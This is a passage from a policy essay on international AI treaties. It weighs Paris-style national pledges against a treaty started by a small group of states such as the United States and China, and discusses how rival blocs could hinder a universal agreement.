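Governments could copy the Paris Agreement and let each state set its own commitments. Every party would publish a plan for its frontier developers, report on it and submit a stronger one every year or two. States would not have to negotiate the content of the plans, and an American president could probably join without a vote in the Senate. Parts of the system already exist, since leading companies publish safety frameworks and California law requires them.

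Governments are often late even with reporting, which is the easy part of such a system. Finke notes that new climate pledges were due in February 2025 and that only 57 of 194 parties had submitted one by September.

A deeper problem is that pledges suit climate change better than they suit the worst risks from AI. Every tonne of carbon dioxide that one country avoids emitting reduces the total, whatever other countries do, so uneven pledges still help. If a single uncontrolled model could cause a catastrophe, the world would be about as safe as its least careful leading developer. A strict pledge from Britain would do little to offset a weak one from the United States or China. Cass-Beggs and colleagues similarly think their safety protocol must eventually apply to every country.

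Pledges would work better for harms that add up, such as fraud or routine cyberattacks, where each country's precautions reduce the total. Writing a pledge could also reveal gaps in a government's preparations, such as having no plan for what to do if one of its companies built a dangerous model.

### A small group first

The last alternative is to let a few willing states begin and open the treaty to others later. A small group could move quickly, and Downs's comparison of environmental treaties favoured small groups with strict rules. Scholefield and colleagues describe a plan by Trager and colleagues that gives outsiders a reason to join. An international body would certify that a state enforced common safety standards, and certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states.

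Small groups have already begun to form, though not around limits on frontier AI. In July 2026, 29 countries signed a treaty in Shanghai founding the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed, as Stan (2026) reports in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*. Two years earlier, Villalobos and Maas had warned that AI law might split into two treaties. One would join the United States and its allies, with safety rules loose enough to protect their lead, and the other would join developing countries under Chinese leadership and stress sharing the benefits. The American treaty has not happened. But a state that has joined one bloc's organisation has less reason to accept the other's standards, so starting small could make a universal treaty harder to reach.

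Which countries join matters more than how many. Most of the 22 leaders who signed the September statement could agree on limits fairly easily, because few of their countries have a frontier developer to restrain. PauseAI's plan puts the United States and China first, then the EU. A treaty between the United States and China would cover most frontier development, and each could make its own limits depend on the other's. They could also get other countries to join, since between them they have much of the market and most of the best models.

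Other states would then be accepting rules they had not written. India had still not signed the Council of Europe's cybercrime convention by 2024, partly because it had not taken part in the negotiations, according to Villalobos and Maas. Balakrishnan told the General Assembly that countries with the most advanced models should not shape the rules alone. A UN framework could reduce resentment if it gave every member a say in the general aims and in how to share the benefits, while the states with frontier developers negotiated the limits in a protocol. This would put the small group inside the framework, but it would still require the United States and China to want a deal.
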